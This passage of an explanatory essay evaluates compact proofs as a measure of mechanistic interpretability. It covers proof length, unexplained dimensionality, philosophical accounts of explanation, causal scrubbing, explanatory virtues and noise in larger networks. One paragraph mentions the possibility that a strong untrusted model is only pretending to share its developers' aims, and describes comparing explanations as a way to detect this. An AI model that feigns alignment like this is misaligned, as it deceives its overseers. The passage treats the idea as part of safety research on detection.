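Later papers support the account of individual neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, and that the neuron's three lists of weights take the simple form Wu and colleagues had observed, in which one pair of vectors determines each list and the output weights follow from the input weights. The theorem holds for every finite group, but only for networks that square their inputs instead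 of applying a ReLU and that train on every possible pair. It also uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate early in training. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, such as S5, the evidence that these networks reach perfect accuracy is experimental.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with unifying the matrix and coset accounts. They studied networks that combine longer sequences of group members, and describe the form of the neurons in their own construction as essentially equivalent to ρ-sets. This equivalence covers only part of what the proofs use. Every vector belongs to some ρ-set, because applying the 120 matrices of a representation to it gives at most 120 vectors. The accuracy bounds also require the sets to be small, every pair to have a neuron and the neurons to share a direction. Neither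 paper shows that trained ReLU networks have these properties, and 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5 lacked at least one of the last two.

The explanation for which representations networks prefer may need revision. Wu and colleagues order representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set, and this order matches the frequencies Chughtai and colleagues measured on S5. But He and colleagues found that higher-dimensional representations were more common in very wide networks trained on S4. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which tend to have larger components in those representations. When Marchetti and colleagues started training from very small weights, their networks instead learned low-dimensional representations first. The number of neurons a representation needs may matter most when neurons are scarce, but none of these experiments tested this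 by varying only the width.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview of open problems for mathematicians, notes that which representations a network uses still varies with the random seed, and that researchers discover this only after training. A ρ-set verifier therefore needs new labels for every network, even when two networks have the same design and training data.

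## Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

In the permutation networks, the most complete account of the mechanism also gave the best bounds. Gross thinks something similar holds in general. When Filan said that mechanistic knowledge makes proofs easier to write, Gross replied that it is necessary, and that finding proofs of a reasonable size is "understanding-complete". The term echoes "NP-complete" from computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for a whole class of other problems. If Gross is right, anyone who could find short proofs about a network would likewise have solved the problem of understanding it.

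Finding a short proof might require understanding how the network works, and reading one might also provide that understanding. Gross and colleagues cautiously make both claims about the largest-number networks, writing that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide" more mechanistic understanding. To test this, they needed a measure of understanding other than proof length.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

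The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the number of free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true. To calculate it, researchers separate the parts of the network whose internal structure the proof uses from the parts it treats as black boxes, then add up the free parameters of the black boxes. The proof assumes nothing about the function a black box computes, so the only way to describe that function is to list its output for every input. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 free parameters.

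In the brute-force proof the whole network is one box. It takes any of 64⁴ lists and returns 64 logits, which makes

64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰,

or about a billion free parameters. The cubic proof divides the network into three circuits and treats the table for each circuit as a box. Three tables with 64 × 64 entries and two small tables for position, with 64 × 4 entries each, make 12,800 free parameters, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation and leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. For lists of twenty numbers the brute-force figure rises to 2¹²⁶, but the figure for the cubic proof is still about 2¹⁴.

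Shorter proofs therefore leave less unexplained, but most of the drop comes from one step that needs little insight. Gross told Filan that getting from brute force to the cubic proof only requires knowing that the network finds the right answer by attending to a single token, not even that this token is the largest. The pattern disappears among the sub-cubic proofs. The low-rank query-key proof leaves about 2¹² parameters unexplained and takes about 2²² operations, while the basic sub-cubic proof leaves twice as many parameters unexplained and takes half as many operations. The measure also does not capture some kinds of knowledge. The mean+diff trick uses knowledge of the direct path and doubles the accuracy bound, but the unexplained dimensionality is about 2¹³ with or without it.

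Unexplained dimensionality is also not independent of proof length. Gross and colleagues describe it as an attempt to capture what a proof has to check by enumeration, and checking more cases takes more operations. A low unexplained dimensionality is not always a sign of insight either. The network has a little over eight thousand weights, so a bare list of them has fewer free parameters than the cubic proof leaves unexplained.

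The places where the researchers got stuck are better evidence that short proofs require understanding. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, which they also do not fully understand. Gross had the same experience with modular addition. Whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he looked closely and found that he did not understand the corresponding part of the network, even if he had thought he did.

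The evidence that short proofs provide understanding is weaker. In an example from Gross and colleagues, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly lowers the bound, which suggests that the last token makes little difference there. But they could already see this in the table, and they report no qualitatively new insight from any of these proofs. The permutation networks are a better example, although what Wu and colleagues learned came from the failed proofs.

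### Faithfulness at a fixed length

Gross and colleagues also asked whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound among proofs of the same length. Some of their sub-cubic proofs replace the query-key table with its largest piece, in which attention depends only on a token's size. This piece approximates the full table more closely in some networks than in others. They measured how closely by dividing the table's largest singular value, σ₁, by its second largest, σ₂. The average ratio is about 620, with a standard deviation of about 130.

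Bounds were tighter for networks with higher ratios. The trend was clearest for a strategy based on singular values, where the best-fitting line was

b/s̄ = 0.00020 × (σ₁/σ₂) + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41. The line therefore accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. An increase of 130 in the ratio goes with an increase of about 2.6 percentage points in tightness. For networks trained on longer lists, including some with a larger vocabulary, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

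This is roughly what one should expect from how the proofs work. A smaller second singular value means a smaller leftover, and a proof that has to allow for less error gives a higher bound. The result confirms that inexact explanations lead to lower bounds, but it concerns only one number describing one part of the network.

When all the proof strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have lower bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The proofs that use the most understanding also compress the computation most, and compression usually lowers the bound. Comparing bounds is therefore fair only between proofs of similar length, and a 70% bound from a sub-cubic proof may reflect a better explanation than a 95% bound from the cubic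 proof.

All these measurements come from 755 small networks of the same design, trained on the same task. Gross and colleagues call the correlations "suggestive" and the evidence as a whole "preliminary".

### Proofs that do not explain

Philosophers have argued since antiquity that a proof can establish a result without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) gives the history, beginning with Aristotle, who distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". Mathematicians make this distinction too. Gregory Brumfiel, who studied a class of number systems that resemble the real numbers, refused to use a standard shortcut that proves a statement for the real numbers and transfers it to all the others. Brumfiel wrote that such proofs "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it".

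A famous example is the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions, then used a computer to check that any map containing one of these arrangements can be coloured if all smaller maps can. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no such map at all. The proof leaves little doubt that the theorem is true, but its explanation of why four colours are enough is a long list of cases that all happen to work.

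Philosophers disagree about what is missing. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that distinguishes its subject from related ones, so that changing the property changes the theorem in a corresponding way. For example, √2 cannot be a fraction p/q, because p² would then equal 2q², but the prime factor 2 appears an even number of times in p² and an odd number of times in 2q². Replacing 2 with 3 or 5 gives a proof for √3 or √5. The argument fails for 4, as it should, since √4 is a whole number.

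Philip Kitcher held that explanation comes from unification, which means deriving the most results from the fewest patterns of argument. *The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, calls Steiner's account local and Kitcher's global, because for Kitcher a proof's explanatory value depends on the rest of mathematics.

Marc Lange thinks that different proofs explain in different ways. If a theorem has a striking symmetry, he thinks an explanatory proof derives the theorem from a similar symmetry in the problem. For example, if a polynomial equation has real coefficients, its non-real solutions come in pairs that differ only in the sign of *i*, the square root of −1. Algebraic manipulation can verify this, but for Lange the reason is that the rules of arithmetic stay the same when −*i* replaces *i*.

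The longer part of a compact proof, the record of running the program, does badly by all these standards. It is a list of millions of additions and multiplications that singles out no property and shows no symmetry. The mathematical argument can do much better. The argument about modular addition comes close to what Steiner asks for, because replacing the ReLU with another function changes the value of one integral, and that value predicts whether the network still works. The argument about permutation networks fits Lange's account, because a symmetry of the idealised model implies that the right answer leads by the same amount on every input.

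Kitcher's standard rewards patterns of argument that can be reused widely, so it may favour methods that give limited insight. Gross told Filan that the methods for bounding errors in the largest-number proofs turned out to be "exactly the same" in the later work on modular addition and groups. These methods are the most widely reusable part of the proofs, but Gross also called this kind of work fiddly and somewhat lacking in insight. Brute force is even more reusable, since it works for any network with finitely many inputs. Kitcher also requires patterns of argument to be stringent, which limits how much credit a very general method can earn, but it is unclear how he would rank these methods.

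Length therefore mostly measures the part of a proof that explains least. A better mathematical argument does make a shorter proof possible, which is a reason to use the measure, but length would still be only an indirect sign of explanation.

None of these philosophical standards is settled enough to refute Gross. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have found a proof that mathematicians regard as explanatory but doesn't fit Steiner's account, and a case where Kitcher's account contradicts mathematicians' judgments. In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro (2020) questions the assumption that a mathematical explanation must be a proof.

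Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos take a more psychological approach, suggesting that an explanatory proof is likely to direct attention to the important step, organise information into a coherent whole, and avoid overloading the reader's working memory. Shortening a proof reduces the load on working memory, but even the shortest useful proofs about the largest-number network involve about two million operations.

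### Lucky finds and hidden effort

A very short proof can also give no insight at all. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying two others:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

Anyone can check this calculation by hand in a few minutes, but it does not show why the number has these factors or how Cole found them.

The same thing is possible with compact proofs, because their length does not include the effort of finding them. The table of gaps in the sub-cubic proofs is a small example, since finding it takes a slow search. An automated system could in principle find a whole proof this way, and its steps might not correspond to any idea a person would recognise. A reader could not tell from the proof's length whether it came from months of careful study or from a blind search.

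This weakens the claim that whoever finds a short proof must understand the network. But a valid proof cannot give a bound that is too high, so one that covers 10³⁶ lists with under a billion operations must still be using some real regularity in the network, even if no one can put that regularity into words.

Filan worried that he might read a proof written by an AI system and still feel unenlightened. Gross replied that a compact enough proof would at least establish that an explanation exists, which people would then have to translate from mathematics into a language that suits the human brain. He thinks the proof might have to be very compact, and that it might help to separate the part about the idealised model from the part that compares that model with the real network. Proofs of different lengths would also let people choose how much detail to take in.

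Gross presents this as a hope, and the history of the four-colour theorem gives some reason for caution. In the 1990s four mathematicians reduced the list of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq could check in full. Yet it is hardly clearer than before why four colours are enough. But 633 cases are still too many for anyone to keep in mind, so this history doesn't show what people could learn from a really short proof.

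A proof might be useful even if nobody ever understood it. Researchers could still judge it by its length and the bound it proves. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes several uses for explanations that no person or AI system understands. For example, developers might compare the explanations of why a weak, trusted model and a strong, untrusted one take similar actions. A difference in structure could be a sign that the stronger model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

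### Comparison with causal scrubbing

That post was written mainly to introduce causal scrubbing, another way of scoring explanations. The test on which the standard account of induction heads did badly used this method. Filan asked Gross why researchers don't simply use causal scrubbing to grade explanations.

To apply causal scrubbing, a researcher divides the network's computation into parts and diagrams how they connect. The explanation is a second, simpler diagram in which each step has a stated meaning and corresponds to one part of the network. The researcher then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

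Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D checks whether at least one of those two is, and part C is irrelevant. Part A should then give equivalent results for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The experimenter can therefore run the network on the first input with A's activation from the second. Part C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many swaps as the explanation allows, with randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

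Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, two partial versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, while the full version scored 72%. More specific explanations allow more swaps, which give them more chances to fail, so a researcher can often raise the score by making the explanation vaguer.

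In the extreme case, the highest-scoring explanation is the network itself. If the explanation includes every part of the network and labels each part with exactly what it computes, each activation can only be swapped for an identical one, so the swaps change nothing and the score is 100%.

Penalising explanations with many steps would not be enough because, as Gross pointed out, someone could draw a diagram with a single step labelled "run the whole network". Filan suggested also penalising the content of each step, for example by compressing its description into a zip file and counting the bits. Gross replied that a network that always finds the largest number could then be explained in very few bits as "it computes the maximum".

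That explanation would also pass causal scrubbing. It allows the experimenter to replace the network's output on one list with its output on any other list that has the same maximum, and the answer would still be right. But the explanation is true of every network that performs the task, whatever its weights, so it leaves out how this one does it. A compact proof has to start from the weights, so it can't leave that out.

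Proofs are also stricter than causal scrubbing about omissions, because leaving out components can lower a proof's bound but never raise it. Redwood Research describes a network that uses a rule of thumb, with other components that suppress it where it does not apply. An explanation that leaves out the suppressing components can make the rule seem more successful than it is, and causal scrubbing may then give that explanation a perfect score. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

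The advantage of causal scrubbing is that researchers can apply it to language models, for which nobody has a useful compact proof. One of its developers wrote in a later review that its main contribution was negative results, and that these led the team to abandon interpretability research. The developer also suggested that other researchers have been slow to adopt the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Gross calls causal scrubbing "pretty great" despite his criticisms, and thinks that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look much like it, but would also count the computation.

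### How current interpretability scores

In early 2025, Filan asked Gross how well mechanistic interpretability had done. Gross answered that, judged strictly by compact proofs, everyone's work is "horrible". He said existing explanations do slightly better than brute force when the proof is long, and give slightly more than a vacuous bound when it is short. For a large language model, he expects a proof could merge texts that differ only in the capitalisation of a word. He thinks most explanations more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would destroy the bound.

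Part of the reason is that researchers often explain only a small part of a network, on a small set of inputs where it does something interesting. Checking such an explanation takes about as much computation as running that part on those inputs, and the explanation does not shorten the rest of the proof. Many researchers also use sparse autoencoders, trained dictionaries that break one layer's activations into features, but these do not show how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Gross thought that crosscoders, which cover many layers at once, came closest to what a proof needs, possibly along with a new method for breaking up a network's weights.

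Later evidence about other tools is not much more encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find unexpected behaviour in language models and explain it by editing the prompts. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This tested prediction, so it does not show how the same tools would score in a proof.

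Gross is more positive about the field than the score alone would imply. He said that researchers who want to be certain a network will never do some particular thing are nowhere close, but that those who want to discover meaningful structure are doing "decently well". He believes they have found most of the structure in the largest-number network, but that an enormous amount remains to be found in language models. He advises anyone who wants a better score to explain the whole network on the whole dataset and to work on the nonlinear steps.

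## Which virtues of a good explanation do compact proofs have?

The compact proofs approach measures an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound. Philosophers of science have proposed many other properties that a good explanation should have. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) combined several lists of these properties into an "Explanatory Virtues Framework" and used it to compare compact proofs with three other interpretability methods. They did this partly because the field had no agreed standard for settling the dispute about permutation networks.

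Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. They contrast virtues with explanatory values, which are the properties researchers prize in practice, whether or not they are related to truth.

### Valid explanations

Before asking whether an explanation is good, Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether it is a mechanistic explanation at all. They take four conditions from their companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025):

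- The explanation is about the model itself, and not about something around it, such as the method for picking words from its output probabilities.
- It refers to real entities inside the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition if there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no such chain.
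- It is falsifiable, so a test could contradict its predictions.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) try to make validity more formal in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They draw on program analysis to propose axioms that a description must satisfy to count as an approximate account of what a network computes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a record of every step of the network's computation on an input the "straightforward explanation". This record meets all four of their conditions and is accurate and precise, but they conclude that it is not a good explanation, mainly because it is so complex. Repeating the record for every input gives the brute-force proof.

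### Where the virtues come from

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four accounts of explanation. In the Bayesian account, accuracy is P(x | E), the probability of the data x if the explanation E is true. Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over the data one would expect if E were true. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall" because it rules out more.

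Some explanations also link observations to each other. Suppose a coin lands heads twice. One explanation is that the coin is fair. Another is that it came from a box of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. Both give each toss a 1/2 chance of heads, but the probability of two heads is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. Co-explanation measures this difference:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E)) ].

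With base-2 logarithms, this quantity is log 1 = 0 for the fair coin and log 2 = 1 for the trick coin. Unification is its average over the data one would expect if the explanation were true. In this example, the average is also 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the trick coin.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope as unification. An explanation is consistent if it contains no contradiction, and fruitful if it gives a high probability to data that nobody had when it was proposed. General relativity was fruitful because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the effect in 1919.

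Simplicity has three versions in the framework:

- Parsimony is the number of entities that the explanation assumes.
- Conciseness is the length of its description in bits.
- Complexity, in Andrei Kolmogorov's sense, is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

A list of the first million even numbers takes many bits to write out, but a one-line program can generate it.

The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

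hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. For example, an explanation with a log accuracy of −40 bits and a complexity of 100 bits scores −140. Adding an exception to cover one awkward observation might raise the log accuracy to −35 but take 12 more bits to state, and the score would fall to −147. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers the score in this way.

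Deutsch's example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld each year. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but any other gods and any other quarrel would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. Every detail of that account is needed to explain the seasons, and it correctly predicts that Australia and Greece have winter at opposite times of year.

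The nomological account comes from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described an explanation as a deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is such a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this law with a claim that is true only by chance, for example that everyone on a particular school board is bald. In their framework, an explanation is nomological, or lawful, if it appeals to general laws or principles about neural networks, even if it is not a full deduction.

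They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

### How compact proofs score

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate how well each method takes account of each virtue, using a rubric with three levels. The other methods are clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and describes the network by what it does with a typical member of each group. These four rows include the virtue on which every method does badly:

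| Virtue | Clustering | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | poor | moderate | good | good |
| Falsifiable | good | good | good | good |
| Unification | poor | poor | poor | poor |
| Lawfulness | poor | poor | poor | moderate |

Compact proofs do well on the causal-mechanistic condition because a bound is usually vacuous unless the researcher knows how the network produces its answers. A sparse autoencoder gives only part of a causal account, because it describes the activations at one point in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers directly optimise accuracy and simplicity when they look for tight bounds and short proofs. Precision also helps, because a vague explanation leaves more for the proof to bound by its worst case.

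Compact proofs score well on falsifiability, but a low bound may reflect a flaw in the verifier rather than in the explanation, as with the coset account.

Compact proofs also score well on being hard to vary, while clustering and sparse autoencoders score moderately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some features in a sparse autoencoder improve its reconstruction of the activations but barely affect the network's output, which makes them effectively free parameters. Researchers can also keep enlarging the dictionary of features without a clear reason.

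Experiments on small networks partly support proofs' high score for being hard to vary. Without the mean+diff trick, the basic sub-cubic bound fell by half. But the proofs also contain adjustable parts. Gross and colleagues searched for the best table of gaps, and Wu and colleagues kept whichever labels gave the highest bound. Anyone can also change a claim that the verifier never uses without affecting the proof, so only the parts of an explanation that the proof depends on are hard to vary in this sense.

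The moderate score for lawfulness is harder to interpret. Every compact proof includes a general statement, because the argument Q holds for any choice of weights. Gross and colleagues, for example, prove their convexity result for attention-only one-layer transformers, whatever those transformers have learned. But these general statements describe the network's architecture and are equally true of an untrained network. A law about which algorithms training tends to produce would be more informative, but none of the proofs relies on one.

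A compact proof is also a deduction of the accuracy from the weights, which is close to the form Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. Philosophers have long known that this form is not enough. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Nor does the form distinguish a compact proof from the brute-force proof, which is also a valid deduction.

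### Two proofs about one network

The proofs about the largest-number network show a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The last three rows of the table below follow from the network's design and the operation count, assuming four bytes per number.

| | Brute-force proof | Cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bound, average | 99.92% | 95.3% |
| Tightness | 1 | 0.954 |
| Operations to check | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
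| Size of the record, written out in full | about 563 terabytes | about 134 megabytes |
| Weights the proof starts from | 8,320 | 8,320 |
| Size of those weights | about 33 kilobytes | about 33 kilobytes |

No proof can be more accurate than the brute-force proof. The cubic proof is 4.6 percentage points less accurate but takes about four million times fewer operations. This is a good tradeoff by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, since their main criticism of the straightforward explanation is that it is complex.

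"Accuracy" in the framework also means how well an explanation fits the data, whereas the bound is on how often the network is right. Dividing the bound by the network's true accuracy removes most of the difference, but the resulting ratio, the tightness, still counts only the network's correct answers. These networks get about 13,000 lists wrong on average. An explanation that predicted exactly which lists those are would fit the data better than one that covered only the correct answers, but its tightness would be no higher.

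### Checking time and the three kinds of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "we may think of" a proof's computational efficiency as its simplicity. But their rubric reserves the top score for methods that measure conciseness or Kolmogorov complexity, and the time it takes to check a proof is neither.

The two proofs show how much these measures can differ. The brute-force proof assumes fewer entities, because it treats the network as a single black box, while the cubic proof divides it into three circuits and two small tables for position. Brute force also has the shorter description. Both proofs need the same 33 kilobytes of weights, but brute force adds only a program of a few lines, while the cubic proof adds a longer program and a convexity argument. The brute-force proof's 563-terabyte record also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the weights and those few lines are enough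 to generate it.

By these counts, brute force is the simpler of the two proofs in all three senses. Conciseness corresponds to checking time only if one writes out every step of the record, even though a much shorter description is available.

Checking time still has an advantage over description length, because it counts the work of unpacking an explanation, though only for a computer. A very short description may take an enormous amount of work to unpack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a further possible virtue, "local decodability", which means that a reader can retrieve one part of an explanation without decoding the whole. They argue that a compressed explanation is of little use to people if every question about it takes heavy computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on description length but concedes that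 standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

With sparse autoencoders, the explanation people get depends on which of two kinds of simplicity they choose. Researchers usually train them to use as few active features as possible for each activation, which is a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) found in *Interpretability as Compression* that this leads to extremely large dictionaries. A large enough dictionary can have a separate feature for every slight variation of a concept, so very few need to be active at once.

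They propose counting bits instead. Suppose one dictionary has a thousand features, of which ten are active, and another has a million, of which seven are active. Picking out one feature takes about 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one. If its strength takes another 8 bits, the totals are

10 × (10 + 8) = 180 bits and 7 × (20 + 8) = 196 bits.

The large dictionary is sparser but has a longer description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey also require "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each feature separately. They tried the method on images of handwritten digits and judged the resulting features easier to interpret. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that description length gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

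Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, go further and split the cost of an explanation in two. Representation complexity, R, is the cost of describing the network's parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity, I, is the cost of relating those parts to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting a network M as an equivalent network M′ improves the explanation only if

R(M) − R(M′) ≥ I(M′) − I(M).

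If the new version takes 500 fewer bits to describe but its parts take 800 more bits to interpret, the reader is worse off. A computer can minimise R because it depends only on the network, but I depends on the reader, and few researchers have tried to measure it.

Proof length does not measure anything corresponding to I, so a proof is not penalised if its steps match no human concept. Gauderis and colleagues hope that compression usually leads to concepts people can understand. They call this assumption explanatory optimism, and their theorems do not prove it.

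### Is the score for unification fair?

All four methods score poorly on unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that interpretability researchers seldom explain many phenomena with the same building blocks. They would like explanations whose parts recur across tasks within one model, as induction heads seem to.

Compact proofs largely lack generality. A bound for a network that finds the largest number gives no information about a network that adds, or about anything else the same network might do. Each new task has needed its own idealised model and program. Even the ρ-set verifier, which covers a family of tasks, gave good bounds for fewer than half of the networks trained on S5.

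The framework's own formula cannot answer this question. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same list, so a complete explanation predicts every answer with probability 1. The joint probability of the answers and the product of their separate probabilities are then both 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0. A full record of the computation therefore gets the same score as a deep insight into the mechanism. The score can be above zero only if the explanation leaves open something that affects the answers to several inputs together, such as how steeply attention rises with a token's size.

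The low score must therefore come from the wording of the rubric, under which a method does poorly if it doesn't favour a unified account over several separate ones. Within a single network, this seems too harsh. A proof that divides the inputs into more cases takes longer to check, so preferring compact proofs does favour explanations that treat many inputs alike.

Philosophers also disagree about what unification is. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts Kitcher's view with Michael Friedman's view that an explanation unifies more if its generalisations cover more situations. The convexity result does fairly well by Friedman's standard for one-layer transformers, but it does not extend to MLPs. The reusable methods for bounding errors have some merit by Kitcher's standard, but they only deal with what an explanation leaves out and do not unify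 the mechanisms of different networks.

Researchers could extend the method to give more credit for unification by proving bounds for several behaviours of the same model and adding up the proof lengths, counting any shared part once. An explanation in which the same component serves many tasks would then have a lower total length.

Compact proofs do better on fruitfulness. Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network, and the same strategies gave useful bounds for the other 150 and for networks that take longer lists as input. These results were new evidence, although the additional networks had the same design and did the same kind of task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness. They cite tests of sparse autoencoders on tasks such as removing knowledge from a model and building robust classifiers, but no comparable test of compact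 proofs.

### Who gave the scores, and to what

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned the scores themselves. They published the rubric so that others can repeat the scoring, but scorers still have to judge, for example, whether a method deals with precision "partially" or in a "quantifiable way".

Jaburi also has a stake in the result. He co-authored Wu and colleagues' paper on permutation networks, and Gross and colleagues credit him with the text of one of their proofs. He presented their method in a seminar posted online in February 2026. Ayonrinde led the work on description length for sparse autoencoders. A favourable verdict would be more convincing from researchers with no such connection, though the connections don't make the scores wrong, and people who have used a method know it best.

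*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent checks throughout the field. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but the two papers could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines that reviewers would keep revising together.

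The comparison between the four methods is also uneven. Clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis each produce explanations and come with ways of evaluating them, while compact proofs only evaluate explanations. Somebody has to find the explanation first, and Gross and colleagues found theirs by inspecting matrices in the usual way. If the explanation behind a proof is causal and mechanistic, this is mostly due to the method that produced it. It would make more sense to use the methods together, with circuits or features as the explanation and a proof as the test.

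### Are simple explanations more likely to be true?

The framework depends on the claim that virtues such as simplicity are signs of truth, which many philosophers doubt. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) credits Bas van Fraassen with distinguishing epistemic virtues, which bear on whether an explanation is true, from pragmatic virtues, which only make it useful. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies van Fraassen's philosophy to machine learning and classes simplicity as pragmatic. On this view, if two theories fit the observations equally well, a scientist may prefer the simpler one for convenience, but its simplicity is not evidence that it is true.

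Compact proofs depend less on the outcome of this debate than most scientific explanations do, because a proof's shortness supports the explanation only when its bound is also tight. A supporter of van Fraassen could accept this, since the bound is a fact about the network and not a matter of taste.

Another criticism is that the list of virtues is too long. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that scientists need only two virtues, fit to the evidence and conciseness. On this view, unifying two theories means widening their scope or reducing their assumptions, so unification doesn't need to be listed separately. If that is right, the two numbers in a compact proof cover nearly every virtue an explanation needs, provided checking time is an acceptable substitute for conciseness.

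By contrast, James Woodward, a philosopher known for work on causal explanation, argues in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* (2024) that finding explanations is a separate goal, which scientists cannot replace by looking for simple or unifying hypotheses. If he is right, a proof could be short and give a tight bound without identifying what makes the network behave as it does.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a shorter list of virtues than Ayonrinde and Jaburi, but includes one that depends on the reader. A useful explanation must be faithful to the computation, legible to people and broad enough to apply beyond the examples that led to it, and all three are necessary. Compact proofs test faithfulness severely and cover every input in the chosen distribution, but they do not test legibility. According to *Unifying VXAI*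 (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, parsimony is one of the most common stand-ins for legibility, but only experiments with people can measure legibility itself. For compact proofs, such an experiment might test whether people who have studied a short proof can predict a network's mistakes better than people who have only seen the network's answers.

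## Why do the bounds become useless in larger networks?

All the useful accuracy bounds so far are for networks with one attention layer or one hidden layer. When Filan asked about compact proofs for GPT-4 or DeepSeek-R1, Gross answered that "realistically, we shouldn't" expect them. For language models as companies deploy them today, he expects little more than brute force with a few nearly identical inputs merged.

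Gross and colleagues name "structureless noise" as a key obstacle. This noise consists of small leftover terms in which nobody has found a pattern. The terms usually do little harm in the network itself, but a proof has to allow for the most harm they could do together.

### Small terms that might all have the same sign

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms that affect a logit, and each term is either 0.01 or −0.01. If they all have the same sign, they change the logit by 100. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about

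0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

The total would go beyond 5 in either direction less than once in a million times. If the right answer leads by 10, the noise would almost never change the answer. But a proof that establishes only the size of the terms must allow for a change of 100, so it has to count the input as wrong.

Adding up the 10,000 terms would give the answer for one input. But the terms differ from input to input, so the checker would have to repeat the sum for every input, which is brute force again.

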